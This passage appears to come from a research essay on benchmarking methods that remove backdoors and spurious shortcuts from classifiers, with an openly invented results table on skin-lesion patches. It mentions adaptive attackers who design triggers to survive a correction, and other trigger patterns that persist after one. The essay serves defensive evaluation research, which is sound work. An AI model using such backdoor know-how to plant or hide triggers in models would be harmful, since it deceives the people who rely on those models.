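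Tuning can favour one condition without anyone noticing. *OoD-Bench* chose settings for two of its three shortcut datasets by performance on the test distribution, because models that use the shortcut do well on data like the training data. That is reasonable for measuring a method's potential, but a developer rarely has data from the test distribution. If a benchmark tunes on triggered images in the backdoor arms and on ordinary validation images in the shortcut arms, a difference between the two conditions may come entirely from the tuning.

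A benchmark also has to report clean accuracy by class. When Yang, Akhtar and colleagues repeated their shortcut experiment on ImageNet, P-ClArC's failure on the affected class was again hard to see in overall clean accuracy, which fell by 2.2 points. Clean accuracy on that class fell by 73 points.

### A sample results table

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of malignant lesions with a pasted patch that a network classifies correctly. A network trained without patches scores 85%.

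| Arm | Uncorrected | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, 1% | 12 | 82 | 31 |
| Flipped labels, 10% | 4 | 80 | 52 |
| Flipped labels, 50% | 2 | 75 | 58 |
| Correct labels, 1% | 84 (not learned) | – | – |
| Correct labels, 10% | 60 | 62 | 80 |
| Correct labels, 50% | 35 | 41 | 77 |
| Natural patches | 30 | 32 | 74 |
| Average of the six learned arms | 24 | 62 | 62 |
| Benign lesions without a patch, lowest arm | 84 | 82 | 82 |

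The two methods tie on the pooled average, and their worst arms are almost equal, at 32% and 31%. But Method A nearly repairs the networks trained on false labels and barely changes those with a shortcut, while Method B does well on both simulated and natural shortcuts. Method B does better against false labels as the cue becomes more common, so its weakness there may have more to do with rare cues than with the labels themselves.

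The last row would expose a network that called every lesion malignant. A real table would also give the spread over seeds. With 300 malignant test images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error from the test images alone is 2.3 points, so Method A's two-point gain on natural patches could easily be due to chance.

### Which claim each result supports

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 53.4% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed included a justification of why they validly measure an important phenomenon. It recommends explaining each step from the definition of the phenomenon to the tasks and measures. For a correction benchmark, this means saying which claim each number supports.

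If a corrected network does about as well on lesions with patches as a network trained without patches, the insertion results are enough to support the claim that it no longer reacts to this particular patch.

To support a claim that the network resists an attacker, the benchmark must also search for other patterns that produce the target class. An attacker isn't limited to the patch in the test, and Abad and colleagues found that other such patterns often survive a correction. The benchmark should run the same search on the network trained without patches, to show how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor. It should also include an attacker who knows the correction method and designs the trigger to survive it.

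Testing reliability under changed data requires worst-group accuracy and, ideally, images from a new site, such as a hospital that contributed no training data. These two tests can give different results. *OoD-Bench* classifies Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with a new hospital at test time, among the datasets where the change comes mainly from new features rather than changed correlations. A corrected network could ignore the patch and still do badly at a new hospital because of an unfamiliar camera. A poor result there is a reason not to use the network, but does not show that the correction failed.

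### Cost

Bell and colleagues tried 16 settings for each method and then repeated the best one with several seeds. With five seeds, this takes 21 runs per method and arm, or 1,470 runs for ten methods across the seven arms. That is manageable for small image networks, and Dunnett and colleagues ran far more experiments on backdoors alone. For large models, a benchmark could drop the 10% arms, which reduces the total to 1,050 runs. This leaves flipped and correct labels at 1% and 50%, plus the natural arm. Dropping the natural arm instead would save fewer runs and remove the only check on whether the simulated results apply to real data.

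### One score or several

Someone choosing a method may prefer a single number, and pooling scores is reasonable if they all measure much the same thing. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that every pair among 12 general AI benchmarks was positively correlated, and that one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance they shared. But when Zhu predicted scores on a held-out benchmark, three factors did slightly better than one with linear models, while the single factor did better with tree-based models, so the case for one score is not settled even for general AI benchmarks.

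The case for pooling is weaker for correction benchmarks, because Waterbirds and NICO++ are negatively correlated. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks with the same concept. Backdoor benchmarks that all report attack success rates on CIFAR-10 might likewise agree because they share a format.

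A pooled score can also favour the model that relies more on the cue. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. On the pooled test data, ordinary training scored 73.9% and IRM with a strong penalty scored 70.4%. When the name contradicted the review, however, ordinary training scored 57.4% and IRM scored 67.1%. Ordinary training had the higher pooled score because it scored 87.0% when the name agreed with the review, compared with 72.6% for IRM.

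The average also depends on which tests the designers include. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows that different subsets of tasks can produce different rankings, and that including several similar tasks gives extra weight to what they measure. In the invented table, the choice of tests can change which method leads, even though the methods stay the same. Leaving out the natural arm would put Method A ahead by 68.0 to 59.6. Adding a second natural arm with the same scores would put Method B ahead by 63.7 to 57.7.

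*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a compromise by combining scores according to the user's preferences. A company that trains on images from strangers might give most weight to the flipped-label arms and choose Method A. A hospital that trains on its own records would probably choose Method B. Both can calculate a single score if the benchmark publishes the result for every arm, but they can't recover those results from an average.

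### Ground truth for natural cues

Experimenters know which images they marked, but a natural shortcut may be unlabelled or unnoticed. Bell and colleagues' tests also need group labels, and when they added errors to those labels, K became less able to detect a shortcut.

Existing annotations sometimes solve this. Grunenwald and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 biographies labelled with profession and gender. They paired a typically male profession with a typically female one, then selected biographies so that gender matched the profession 99% of the time in one training set and 80% in another. The cue was natural, but they controlled its strength. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy with the association reversed was 43.4% for ordinary training and 78.8% for IRM. (They also made a quarter of the profession labels wrong, which probably increased reliance on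 gender.)

Images that share a labelled cue may also share others. The ISIC patches come from a study of children, so a network could also learn features of children's skin. To check for this, researchers can cover the patches in the test images with skin from elsewhere in the picture, as Yang, Akhtar and colleagues did for their corrections. If a network trained on the natural arm still favours "benign" for these lesions more than a network trained without any images from that study does, it has probably learned another cue from those images. Pasting patches onto other lesions would not detect that cue, so the natural arm needs both tests.
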